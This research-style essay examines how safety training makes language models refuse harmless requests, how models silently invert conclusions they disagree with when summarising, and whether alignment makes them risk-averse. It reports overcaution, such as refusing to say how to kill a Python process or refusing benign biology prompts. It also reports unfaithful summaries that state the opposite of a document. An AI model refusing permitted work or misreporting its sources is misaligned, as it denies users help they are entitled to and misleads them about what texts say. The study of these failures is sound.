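*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that the stated confidence of chat models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, which suggests that post-trained models keep more usable information than those probabilities imply. Newer tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't show that advantage. For the larger Llama 3.1 model in chat format, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.109 from the probabilities of the four options and 0.414 from stated percentages. These figures aren't fully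 comparable, because the four probabilities have to add up to 100%, while a model that states a percentage for each option separately can give 80% to all four.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a single temperature setting corrected much of the miscalibration in an early Anthropic model trained on human preferences. Raising the temperature lowers probabilities that are too high. On multiple-choice questions it doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the model gives the same answers with less confidence.

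Adjusting the temperature helps with abstention only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. In Huang's study, confidence separated them only weakly among near-certain answers. About 75% of these answers were right in both Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, and discarding the least confident fifth raised accuracy to 77.7% and 79.3%, respectively. A better temperature could correct the models' confidence from 95% to 75%. If an error loses 9 points, a model should then abstain on nearly all of these questions, including most of the three quarters it would have answered correctly.

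## How safety training affects the reading of ambiguous requests

A model may have a reason to withhold an answer it knows, because people can make the same request for very different reasons. A worried parent, a novelist or someone who wants to hurt a flatmate could all ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, also changes how the model treats requests like this one, which are probably harmless but might not be.

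### A bet on who is asking

Suppose 98% of the people who send a certain request are benign, an answer is worth 1 point to each of them, and each misuse costs 30. Refusing everyone scores 0. Answering everyone earns an average of

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.98 − 0.60 = +0.38

per request, so the model should answer. If misuse costs 60, the average is 0.98 − 1.20 = −0.22 and the model should refuse, even though 49 of every 50 people it turns away meant no harm. With a benefit of 1 and a misuse cost of H, answering pays when the share of misusers is below 1/(1 + H). That is about 3.2% when misuse costs 30 and 1.6% when it costs 60. H should include only the damage that the answer adds. If a misuser could find the same instructions with a quick web search, refusing prevents little.

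A model can therefore refuse a harmless request for two reasons. It may estimate the share of misusers correctly and apply a high H, deliberately accepting that it will turn away some honest users, or its estimate may be wrong. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a program, and practically nobody who asks it has violence in mind, so no sensible H justifies a refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Meta's Llama 2 refusing to answer this question, saying it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

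Developers acknowledge in their written rules that refusals have downsides. Anthropic writes in the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to have, that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best policy for the whole group, which is the calculation above without numbers. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million could do harm with them, which implies an H of about a million if the benefit is 1. Others are fine even if most senders mean badly, because they could do little damage. Anthropic also lists symptoms of over-caution, such as citing unlikely harms, adding needless caveats, lecturing, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

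Under OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, the assistant should similarly assume good intentions and should not refuse a borderline or hypothetical question unless answering would cause or facilitate harm. Neither developer gives a value for H, so these rules set the direction of the trade-off but not how far to take it.

### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Refusals like Llama 2's come from the way models learn to refuse. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any prompt that the network processes in a similar way. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write this as

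change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where x is the training prompt, x′ is some other prompt, and K measures how similar their gradients are. (A prompt's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights.)

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. The similarity between these two kinds of prompt (K) was high from the start and stayed high, so further training of the same kind doesn't help the models tell them apart. In the early and middle phases of training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

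#### What the model picks up on

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the words that cause refusals. Most of the text in a harmful training prompt is harmless. "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains one objectionable word, but training also pairs the refusal with "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

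To test this idea, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts, removing only the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and securely. The researchers then wrote versions that were progressively less like the original. They gave all of these versions to a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been removed, both before and after training it to refuse again.

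| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training on refusals only | Refused after training with 80% of the weight on helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals become rarer as the prompt gets less similar to the training example, as the similarity account predicts. But in the last column, a request that shares only the general meaning of a harmful one is still refused nearly half the time.

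The usual remedy is to add more helpful examples, but their subject mattered more than their number. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples in the mix, the Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of grade-school math problems and 99.1% of database queries, having refused almost none before. With 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers, it refused 1.0% and 5.4%, respectively. But it also complied with 8.0% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark, up from 1.4% with the general-purpose examples.

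The experiment by Xue and colleagues is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't reliably show how often the mechanism operates in products. No commercial assistant refuses most arithmetic, and they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

#### Why correct examples don't fully fix it

Developers can also train on risky-sounding harmless prompts with helpful answers attached. Models still refuse some of them, and Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. Take one such prompt, and let m be the log-probability of refusing it minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. A training step of size η on harmful examples, whose average gradient is ḡ, changes m by approximately

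Δm ≈ η ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩.

Here g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that the harmless prompt would produce if its target were a refusal or a helpful answer, respectively, and the angle brackets measure how closely two directions align. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ḡ aligned more closely with g_refuse than with g_help, so each training update on a harmful prompt tends to push the model towards refusing the harmless one. Gradients from harmful examples also resemble one another, so their effects add up, while gradients from harmless examples vary more in direction.

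Chen and colleagues also plotted the network's internal state for each prompt. Harmful prompts and risky-sounding harmless ones formed separate groups at layer 13, then overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. The overlap may partly be an artefact of projecting thousands of dimensions onto two. If it's real, it resembles what Huang and colleagues found for near-certain errors, where the middle of the network held information that the output didn't reflect. Chen and colleagues' fix removes the shared refusal direction from the updates that harmless prompts produce, and trains the model to keep the two groups apart. It beat the next-best method on over-refusal by up to a relative 14%, with a slight gain in safety.

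### An audit of both errors

A model that never refuses has no over-refusal, so a refusal rate on harmless prompts should be reported with the rate on harmful ones. Two older tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain both kinds of prompt. XSTest has 250 hand-written harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like the one about Python, and matches them with unsafe prompts of similar form. OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-generated prompts in ten categories, a subset of hard ones, and a set of toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything.

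In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas ran both tests on 21 open-weight models. They also used ToxiGen, which contains hate speech about particular groups, and BOLD, which contains mostly harmless openings of text about people. The models gave more than 7.1 million responses in total. A language model classified each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and a second model from another developer classified them again. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that were refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that got an unsafe answer.

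| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

Across the models, Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of answering harmful ones, and concluded that refusing more is essentially unrelated to safety. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on Airavata, a small Indian model that does badly on both measures. Recalculating from the published OR-Bench rates for 22 models gives −0.02 with Airavata and about −0.38 without it. Among the other models, those that refuse more harmless prompts tend to answer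 fewer harmful ones, but the correlation is weak and could be due to chance.

The answering rule may explain why the two measures are only weakly linked. If two models were equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and differed only in H, the one that refused more would comply with fewer harmful requests. But a model that is better at telling them apart can do well on both measures, as Qwen-2.5-7B does here, and a worse one can do badly on both. A group of models that differ in both H and this ability will therefore show little correlation between the measures.

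Some refusals in the audit look like responses to a trigger word. Llama-3-8B refused to engage with a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because its reply might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Protection was much weaker in other cases. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model.

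The audit's over-refusal figures are more dependable than its harmful compliance figures. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356, mostly because they treated half-answers and answers with disclaimers differently. The OR-Bench rates don't support Al Hasan and Biswas's claim that each model family keeps its character across generations. Over-refusal fell from 11.1% in Llama-3-8B to 3.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3% in Llama-3.3-70B. The audit covers only open-weight models and English prompts, and most of the models are at least a generation behind the assistants people now use.

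### Current models and the filters around them

Leading models now rarely refuse harmless requests just because they contain trigger words. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to be harder.

Developers' own reports, based on tests they designed and ran themselves, agree with the lower figures. Anthropic describes over-refusal as very low in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and its system card for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes it as rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, adds fewer judgmental caveats, and handles harmful requests more safely.

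Biology is a clear exception. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The exact rates are uncertain because the set has only 12 prompts, each tried five times. But Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1% of the whole benchmark under the same standard wording, so the prompts don't make refusal inevitable.

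Many assistants now run behind classifiers, separate programs that screen a request before the model answers it, so users often can't tell whether the classifier or the model refused their request. Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. The classifier blocked 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused about three quarters of what looked like over-refusal by the model.

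Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, though most outside testers received a refusal instead. This is deliberate over-refusal, in which the developer sets a high H and accepts that some harmless requests will be flagged.

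The safeguards affected some tests much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, which moved it from second place to 94th. On another test, made up of long tasks for AI agents, the safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks. An average over all sessions doesn't show these differences, because most sessions don't involve biology or computer security.

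Anthropic has since loosened the filters with an August update that cut biology blocks by about 85% but still bars work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic kept a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the new model is more capable there. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards. Fable scores 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the lost tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

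A less blunt option is to learn more about who is asking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic keeps the strong safeguards on Fable, the public version, and offers the same model as Mythos to organisations that pass a verification programme. Verification lowers the share of misusers, so answering can be justified at the same H.

### Between answering and refusing

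A model can also give a partial answer, such as a general explanation without operational detail. Suppose this answer is worth 0.7 to an honest user and does only 5 points of damage when misused. If 2% of users would misuse it, its expected value is 0.98 × 0.7 − 0.02 × 5 = +0.59, which is higher than that of the full answer at either of the earlier misuse costs.

OpenAI built this idea into GPT-5 in 2025 under the name safe completions. Its earlier training taught models to judge whether the user's intent was harmful and to refuse or comply accordingly. That works badly for subjects like biology and cybersecurity, where intent is easy to hide and a general answer is safe but a detailed one could help an attacker. Safe-completion training focuses on the output instead, rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. OpenAI reported that the change made answers more helpful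 and also safer, especially on these dual-use requests.

OpenAI now uses the safe completion rate as its main safety score for GPT-6 Astra. The score measures only whether responses break a rule, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. It's informative only alongside a measure of over-refusal, which OpenAI plots next to it.

The model can also ask what the user wants. If each misuse counts as −60, answering everyone averages −0.22 per request. If asking about purpose lowers the value of each honest user's answer by 0.1, for time and annoyance, and half the misusers give themselves away or leave, the average becomes 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 60 = +0.28. If every misuser lies, it is −0.32, which is worse than answering everyone without asking. With these numbers, asking is better than refusing only if it stops more than about a quarter of misusers. Clarifying questions are therefore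 much better for working out what a request means than for detecting bad intent.

#### Answers that silently change the task

A model can also appear to comply while doing something milder than the user asked. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with summaries. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of a research institution. The documents in each pair were identical except that one reached a conclusion the model would accept and the other a conflicting one. A faithful summary reports either conclusion as written, though the model may add a separate disclaimer.

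All 22 model versions were less faithful when summarising conclusions they disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version of the open Tülu 3 model faithfully summarised 90.9% of the documents it disagreed with on sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias. After preference optimization with DPO, this fell to 36.3%. Most of the drop came from summaries that stated the opposite of the document without acknowledging it (silent inversion), which rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

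Someone who reads such a summary may come away correctly informed about vaccines but wrong about what the document claims. That is harmless if they only wanted to know about vaccines, but not if they are checking the document for errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inverted only 1.3% of conflicting documents on these subjects but refused to summarise 46.6% of them. Users can at least see that it refused and look elsewhere.

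Safety training explains at most part of the gap. In a training run without the safety examples, fine-tuning still added 8.7 points to the gap and DPO added another 11.5, so some of the effect comes from a general preference for what the model believes, which would exist without any concern about harm. The scoring also complicates the link to safety training, because it counts a summary as a failure when it replaces "confirmed" with "claims", a change many editors would prefer.

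### Does caution about harm bring caution about facts?

The Tülu results suggest that a model can start overriding its sources far more often without expressing doubt much more often. Silent inversions multiplied, while hedged summaries of the same documents rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. In the smaller Tülu 3 model that Huang and colleagues tested, the same DPO stage more than doubled factual errors made with near-certainty. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the DPO stage raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question.

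In two recent Anthropic releases, caution about harmful requests and caution about uncertain facts changed in the same direction. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, refused more harmless ones too, and hallucinated less. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On factual questions without web access, it abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. But new releases differ from old ones in training data, size and much else, so two comparisons can't show that one kind of caution causes the other.

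A proper test would post-train two copies of a base model identically, except for leaving the safety examples out of one, and compare how often each abstains on ordinary factual questions. Zahraei and colleagues trained with and without safety examples, but measured the faithfulness of summaries rather than abstention.

On the similarity account, refusal training would spread to questions about obscure facts only if the network processed them somewhat like harmful requests. That resemblance doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer, so any extra abstentions would be as likely on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't. Such a test might therefore find that coverage drops while selective risk stays about the same.

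## Whether alignment makes models averse to risk in general

Refusal training can make models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It might also make them cautious about choices that could harm nobody, such as how much of a $10 stake to bet. Such a model would be risk-averse in the strict sense, turning down even favourable gambles. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) argue in *AI as Decision-Maker* that alignment has this effect, and that companies relying on aligned models could invest too little as a result.

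### A survey and a training experiment

Ouyang and colleagues gave 50 language models five tasks, 100 times each. Two are self-descriptions, in which the model calls itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The other three are choices. In one, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the amount bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. In another, it picks one of six coin flips, ranging from one that pays 28 either way to one that pays 2 or 70. In the third, it divides money between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds after seeing their past returns and volatility.

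Claude 3.5 Haiku called itself risk-averse every time, GPT-4o called itself risk-neutral in 99% of its answers, and Baichuan2-13B always called itself risk-loving. Models ranked safer on a public leaderboard tended to be more risk-averse, but safety rank explained less than a tenth of the variation in the two tasks reported in the main text.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether alignment causes risk aversion by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, on 178 questions with approved answers, about 60 each for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In a typical harmlessness item, the assistant declines to recommend a knife for a murder. The helpfulness and honesty items are everyday questions, such as how to download a file or why the sky is blue. They trained one version of the model on each set and a fourth on all three.

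| Version | Calls itself risk-averse | Willingness to take risks (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Coin flip chosen (A = 1, F = 6) | Share in stocks (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35 of 100 | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 100 of 100 | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 100 of 100 | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 100 of 100 | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 100 of 100 | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

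The model with combined training took less risk than the starting model on every measure. The 2024 version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, surveyed 30 models and found a similar shift in a different Mistral model. Combined training raised the share of risk-averse self-descriptions from 15% to 98%, excluding refusals. When the model could bet up to $10 with even odds of doubling or losing the stake, its average bet fell from $6.98 to $1.82.

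Ouyang and colleagues also gave the combined training to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on the ethical questions lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. The estimate uses 500 trials per model but is based on only five changes in ethical score, one for each model. Mistral's score changed the most. GPT-4o already scored above 90%, and its score and appetite for risk barely changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that are already heavily aligned.

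### Why the choices are hard to interpret

The models' self-descriptions don't reliably match their behavior. The helpful version of Mistral always called itself risk-averse, yet it put more money into stocks than the starting model and reported more willingness to take risks. The harmless and helpful models almost always called themselves risk-neutral in the 2024 version of the study, but always risk-averse in the 2025 version, which used a different starting model and a reworded question.

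The $10 bets also have problems. The even bet from 2024 has an expected gain of zero, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer any amount, and betting nothing gives up no expected profit. The newer bet is ambiguous. If a winner keeps the stake as well as the prize, each dollar bet gains 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155 on average, and a risk-neutral agent should bet everything. If the prize includes the stake, each dollar bet loses 0.175 on average, and the agent should bet nothing. A model that bets nothing may therefore be following the second interpretation rather than showing risk aversion.

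The coin flips are a cleaner test. Option B pays 24 or 36, an average of 30, while option E pays 12 or 60, an average of 36. The model with the combined training chose B all 100 times, giving up 6 in expected value each time. But the prompt lists the options from safest to riskiest, so a model with a habit of answering "B" would also look risk-averse.

Ouyang and colleagues then told each model what attitude to risk it should adopt. The starting model bet $8.76 when told to be risk-loving, $7.16 when told to be risk-neutral and $1.78 when told to be risk-averse. The harmless model followed the instruction even more closely, with bets of $9.00, $4.39 and $0.10. The model with the combined training bet nothing under all three instructions and chose option B every time in the coin-flip task. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion that prompts cannot override. The training could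 equally have left the model giving one fixed answer to each question, whatever the instruction.

That second explanation doesn't account for every result. In the 2024 version, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models stock and bond returns from different periods. The model with the combined training put 35% of its money into stocks when given returns from outside recessions, but only 4% when given returns from recessions. The starting model's share fell much less, from 54% to 43%. The aligned model's answers therefore depended on the numbers in that task. But US stocks lost money on average in those recessions, so a risk-neutral investor would have avoided them too.

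Another difficulty is that Ouyang and colleagues compare each trained model with its own starting point, which doesn't separate the effect of ethical content from the effect of fine-tuning on a few dozen short answers. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17% after the combined training, which suggests that the training disturbed more than the model's values. A useful control would be a model trained on 178 ordinary answers about cooking or geography. Ouyang and colleagues also call Mistral-7B-Instruct their base model, but it had already been through post-training, so the experiment measures the effect of additional post-training.

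### A forecast near zero

The warning about underinvestment comes from a forecasting exercise. Ouyang and colleagues gave the Mistral models transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019, in which executives discuss results with investors. They split each transcript into pieces and asked the models how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. "Increase substantially" scored 1, "increase" 0.5, "decrease" −0.5 and "decrease substantially" −1. "No change" and "no information is provided" both scored 0.

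The average score was 0.124 for the starting model, 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the version with all three kinds of training. Ouyang and colleagues describe the last as excessively cautious. But the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of its scores were all exactly zero, so at least half the transcripts scored zero. A pessimistic forecaster would predict cuts, but this model hardly ever predicted either cuts or increases. The published scores don't show whether it gave nearly the same answer to everything or often replied that the text contained no information. The second would be abstention, which would be correct for many passages of an earnings call.

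The partly aligned models' scores are even harder to attribute to excessive caution. They were lower than the starting model's but predicted companies' actual spending two quarters later more reliably. The starting model's scores had only a marginally significant link to that spending, and the combined version's had no significant link. At least some of the drop may therefore have come from removing unfounded optimism.

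Ouyang and colleagues repeated the exercise on 500 transcripts, asking all five models to act either as outside investors or as managers of the company. The aligned versions scored near zero in both roles. The researchers take this as a sign that alignment fundamentally changes how models process risk, but models that repeated a standard answer would also score the same in both roles.

### Newer models and portfolios

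Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured risk attitudes in twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Gemma 4. They offered pairs of portfolios, each with a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ in percent, and had the model choose by giving a single letter. They then fitted a simple formula for how much the model values a portfolio:

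V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

If β is zero, only the expected return matters, and a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3.

That range is wide enough to change decisions. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. Qwen's β gives them values of 5.2 and 7.8, which favors the riskier portfolio, while Ministral's gives 3.0 and −3.6, which favors the safer one.

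Buchanan and Foster also found that irrelevant details affected the choices. When the two portfolios were identical, most models still strongly favoured one of the letters used to label them, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others should not change the odds between the original two, but it often did. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a more than fivefold change in those odds. The models nearly always ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences was unstable.

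This is fairly good evidence that post-trained models are risk-averse about portfolios when they answer immediately. It doesn't show that post-training made them so, because Buchanan and Foster tested no base models. Base models might have the same preference, since they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of advice to avoid financial risk. The studies by Ouyang's group don't settle the question either. Buchanan and Foster's method could, because it needs only the probabilities of the letters A and B, which a base model also provides. Applying it to each published stage of Tülu 3 would show whether risk aversion rises after fine-tuning, after preference training or not at all.

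Post-training doesn't always leave a model risk-averse. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested two post-trained models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, on choices between a gamble and a series of guaranteed amounts. They fitted prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains and losses, to the choices. In prospect theory, a gain of x dollars is worth x^α, and α above 1 indicates a taste for risk. Losses are multiplied by λ, which is above 1 for someone who dislikes a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

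For Llama, α was about 1.22 and λ about 0.5, so the model was risk-seeking and gave losses relatively little weight. Leaving aside the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, an agent with this α would value a coin flip for $200 or nothing at about $113, although its expected value is $100. OLMo was nearly risk-neutral, with both numbers close to 1.

These estimates don't directly contradict the others, because Liu and colleagues asked the models to answer as 400 invented people. The models should have given more cautious answers for some of these people than for others, but the fitted values barely changed with age or sex. The models may have been repeating a standard answer, as with Mistral's coin flips.

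### Avoiding action is not the same as avoiding harm

A model can also seem cautious because it is biased toward doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from failing to act.

Suppose a disease kills 5 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 1 in 10,000. A doctor who wants to minimise expected harm should vaccinate, and so should a risk-averse doctor, because vaccination lowers both the chance of death and the uncertainty about the outcome. A doctor with a strong omission bias won't, because a death from the vaccine would result from something the doctor did. If the clinic instead vaccinates every child unless the doctor cancels the appointment, the risks are the same, but the biased doctor will let the vaccination go ahead because that requires no action.

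*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several chatbots with a representative sample of Americans on dilemmas that set the overall benefit of an act against a moral rule. The chatbots favoured inaction more often than people did, and the same pattern appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

Most of the models were also biased towards the word "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" 80% of the time, and "no" to "Should I stay silent?" 60% of the time. It favours silence in 80% of cases with the first wording but only 40% with the second. Averaging the two gives 60%, a modest preference for inaction that a study using only the first wording would greatly exaggerate.

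Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that both biases probably come from fine-tuning for use as chatbots. This is more direct evidence about the effect of post-training than any of the economic studies provide, but it doesn't identify which part of post-training causes the biases. The bias towards "no" might come from learning to refuse, or from something else the models learn in chatbot training.

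### One trait or several habits

If post-training made models cautious in general, a model that was cautious in one task would tend to be cautious in others. The 50-model survey by Ouyang and colleagues offers some support for this. Models' self-described attitudes to risk predicted their choices in the expected direction wherever the link was statistically significant, and Mistral's combined training reduced risk-taking in all five tasks.

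But there are large exceptions. Zephyr-7B described itself as risk-averse in 99% of its answers, but had the highest rating of any model for willingness to take risks. Gemma-2-9B bet none of its $10, yet put about 70% of its money into stocks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama took more risk than OLMo in the lottery choices but put less money into stocks.

Developers can also change a model's attitude to financial risk without ethical training. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on portfolio choices, aiming for a β of 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On new portfolios, the measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The original model's β was about 0.009, so both versions became less risk-averse. Liu and colleagues used DPO to teach models to match the risk attitudes of the people they imitated, which for some people meant favouring risky statements over safe ones.

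On this evidence, caution in language models is more likely to be several separate habits than one trait. Alignment training can make a model avoid gambles, as it probably did to some extent in Mistral, but it doesn't seem to do so reliably. A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how it would invest someone's savings. Anyone planning to use a model for investing should test it on investment choices, with the options in more than one order.

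## How strongly models word claims when the evidence is weak

A model that answers still has to choose how much to claim. Suppose a user asks about a drug, and the only evidence is a trial in which symptoms improved in 12 of 20 patients on the drug and 8 of 20 on a placebo, a difference of 20 percentage points. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +50 points, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

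Suppose a trial of 40 patients finds that symptoms fell more with a drug than without it, but the difference could be due to chance. "The drug works" leaves out both the size of the trial and the possibility of chance. "The drug reduced symptoms in this trial" covers only these patients but still attributes the difference to the drug. "One small trial suggests a benefit" makes clear how little evidence there is and leaves the cause open. If a trial of 4,000 patients later found no effect, the first sentence would be false, the second doubtful and the third still true.

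There are at least four ways to weaken a claim. Take "The drug raises the improvement rate by 20 points" as the starting point:

| Way to weaken it | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the stated probability | "The drug probably raises the improvement rate by 20 points" |
| Narrow the scope | "In this trial, the improvement rate was 20 points higher with the drug" |
| Make it less specific | "The drug raises the improvement rate" |
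| Name the source | "According to one trial with 40 patients, the drug raises the improvement rate by 20 points" |

A model can add "probably" to a weakly supported claim to express less confidence without changing the claim itself. It can also change the claim to one more likely to be true by narrowing its scope or dropping a detail. Naming the source, such as a study of 40 patients, lets readers judge the evidence for themselves, but this only helps if they know how little such a small study can show.

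A model can often weaken a claim instead of abstaining. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to a drug having a benefit of about 20 points, 65% to the drug having any benefit, and 99% to a trial having recorded that 20-point difference. If the threshold for answering is 75%, the model can't say that the drug works, but it can report the difference recorded in the trial.

*RIGOURATE* (2026) scored scientific claims for exaggeration and found that the more overstated ones contained more words like "guaranteed" and "completely", more exact quantities, and slightly fewer verbs like "demonstrate". Replacing "demonstrates" with "suggests" may therefore leave the exaggeration in place.

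### Summaries that claim more than the study

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in most fields, a language model detected hedges in nearly all the journal articles it rated. A model that summarises a paper could therefore keep its claims modest just by staying close to the paper's wording.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether ten models overgeneralize scientific findings when summarizing them. They collected 4,900 summaries of papers from leading science and medical journals, 4,300 based on abstracts and 600 on full articles. They called a conclusion generalized if it described a whole category without any quantity ("the drug works"), put a past result into the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one paper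 reported that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug is an effective and safe treatment option for them.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained many more:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
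|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

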